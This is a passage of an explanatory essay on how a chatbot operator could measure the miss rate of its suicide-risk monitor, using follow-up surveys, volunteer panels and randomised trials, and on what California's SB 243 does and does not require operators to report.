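Some newer methods need less feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) describes some that learn the true label only when the prediction was right or the set contained it, so a missing label reveals an error. When a label is missing because a user closed a chat window, it doesn't show whether the prediction was wrong.

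### Outcomes that an intervention hides

If the promise is about later harm, the company also can't observe what would have happened without the intervention. Suppose a monitor flags 100 users, 40 of whom would have harmed themselves without help, and the intervention prevents half of those cases. The company would record only 20 cases of self-harm, so the monitor would look half as accurate as it was. A system that adjusted to this record might flag fewer people and withdraw help that was working.

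Feng and colleagues study this problem with a model that predicts whether hospital patients will need to return within 30 days. If clinicians arrange follow-up appointments for patients with high predicted risk, the model's positive predictions look worse than they are and its negative ones look better. Statisticians can correct for this by giving more weight to patients whose follow-up decision was unusual for their level of risk. But the correction only works if, at each level of risk, some patients get follow-up and others don't. A monitor that always acts above a fixed threshold leaves no untreated users above it for comparison.

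*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that valid monitoring is still possible if the decision to treat does not depend on the patient's likely outcome after accounting for the recorded information, or if any bias in who gets treated stays constant over time. A company that keeps adjusting its thresholds could easily violate the second condition.

A promise about the user's state at the time of the message avoids the counterfactual problem because a later banner cannot change that state, but the company still has to find out what the state was.

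### Three ways to learn more

One option is to ask a random sample of users a follow-up question. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) show in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* that random checks can keep a system calibrated even if nobody ever checks the predictions it acts on. They mention safety monitoring of language models as an application. For each case, their algorithm either makes a prediction or obtains the true label. Over a million cases, it obtains about 10,000 labels. With 100 candidate thresholds, their formula guarantees average coverage within about 5.3 percentage points of the target.

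Those 10,000 questions would reach only about 15 users in crisis, so the average coverage would reveal little about the miss rate. The proof also assumes that the sequence of cases was fixed in advance, and this assumption fails if users change what they write in response to the monitor. Some users also won't answer. If 40% of the 1,350 detected users answer a follow-up question but only 20% of the 150 missed users do, the measured miss rate is 5.3% instead of the true 10%.

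Another option is a panel of volunteers who regularly report their feelings and let researchers compare the reports with their chats. Including many people with a history of suicidal thoughts makes true cases much easier to find. If 5% of members are in crisis in a given week, a panel of 1,180 would provide 59 cases. The resulting miss rate would apply only to people like the panel's members, who may write differently because they know researchers are watching.

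Researchers who collect such reports also have to respond to them. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that encourages people to use crisis services when real-time monitoring detects suicidal thoughts. Such a tool makes a panel safer, but it gives members help that ordinary users don't get, so the members' later outcomes can't be assumed to match those of ordinary users.

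Randomised trials can measure the effects of low-risk interventions. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock randomly assigned users of the mental health app Koko to test an automated risk assessment and a prompt to use crisis resources. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) ran a similar trial on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. They recruited 1,222 visitors who had severe suicidal thoughts, according to a questionnaire, and were reluctant to contact the helpline. Half received advice tailored to their reason for holding back, and the other half received the site's usual advice.

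Among those who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group and 35.7% of the other group used the link to the helpline. The tailored advice therefore had no clear effect on immediate contact, though people who received it said they were more likely to get in touch later. The helpline is anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether they did.

More than a third of the participants (36.8%) closed the page early. If none of them would have used the link, the rates of use are 20% for the tailored group and 24% for the other group. If all of them would have, the rates are 60% and 58%, which reverses the order. A chatbot company would probably lack outcomes for an even larger share of people, since its users did not sign up for a study.

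A trial also doesn't reveal each user's hidden state, and it needs many participants when the outcome is rare. Detecting a fall in self-harm from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 people in each group. If a company can adopt only one of these remedies, random follow-up questions seem the best choice, because they produce first-party labels for ordinary users, including those the monitor did not flag. A trial is worthwhile when the company wants to claim that its interventions reduce harm.

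### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish its details. The protocol must include referring users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts. This referral duty therefore doesn't cover a user in crisis who gives no sign of it.

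From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the protocols for handling users' suicidal thoughts and for restricting what the chatbot says about such thoughts. It may not include anything else. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law does not require them to state any error rate, such as how often those methods miss cases or raise false alarms.

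The number of referrals is a poor substitute for measuring sensitivity, because monitors with different sensitivities can make the same number of referrals. The monitor with 90% sensitivity makes 11,335 referrals per million users, of which 1,350 are correct. A monitor that detects only half of the users in crisis could also make 11,335 referrals, with 750 correct and 10,585 false.

An earlier version of the bill required reports of how often suicidal thoughts came up, regular third-party audits, and a published summary of the findings, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly. Amendments in the Assembly removed the audits, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature. People injured by a violation can still sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but a high miss rate is not in itself a violation.

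### A statement that others can check

Companies are therefore free to describe their monitors in general terms. Anthropic writes that its detection systems are "regularly evaluated and updated to improve their effectiveness", which is a description and not a guarantee. A vague guarantee sounds more precise:

> Our monitor is 95% effective at protecting vulnerable users.

The 95% could refer to accuracy, sensitivity or the share of all users who came to no harm. A useful statement, with invented figures, would be longer:

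From March 1 to May 31, 2027, we randomly selected 400,000 adult users who wrote in English, whether or not our monitor had flagged them. After a conversation, we asked each whether they had been thinking of suicide during it, and 156,000 answered. Of the 234 who said yes, the monitor had failed to show 6 a helpline number. We estimate with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 5% of users who would say yes. The upper limit is 5% for users under 25 (1 miss in 93) and 7.3% for older users (5 in 141). These figures do not cover people who ignored the question or hid such thoughts, and we did not measure whether the number prevented harm. We will repeat the survey whenever we change the monitor.

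An outside tester could repeat this survey. If 20 of 234 users in crisis had seen no number, the tester would have good evidence that the miss rate was above 5%. No survey could contradict the vague statement, because the company could always choose another meaning for "effective".
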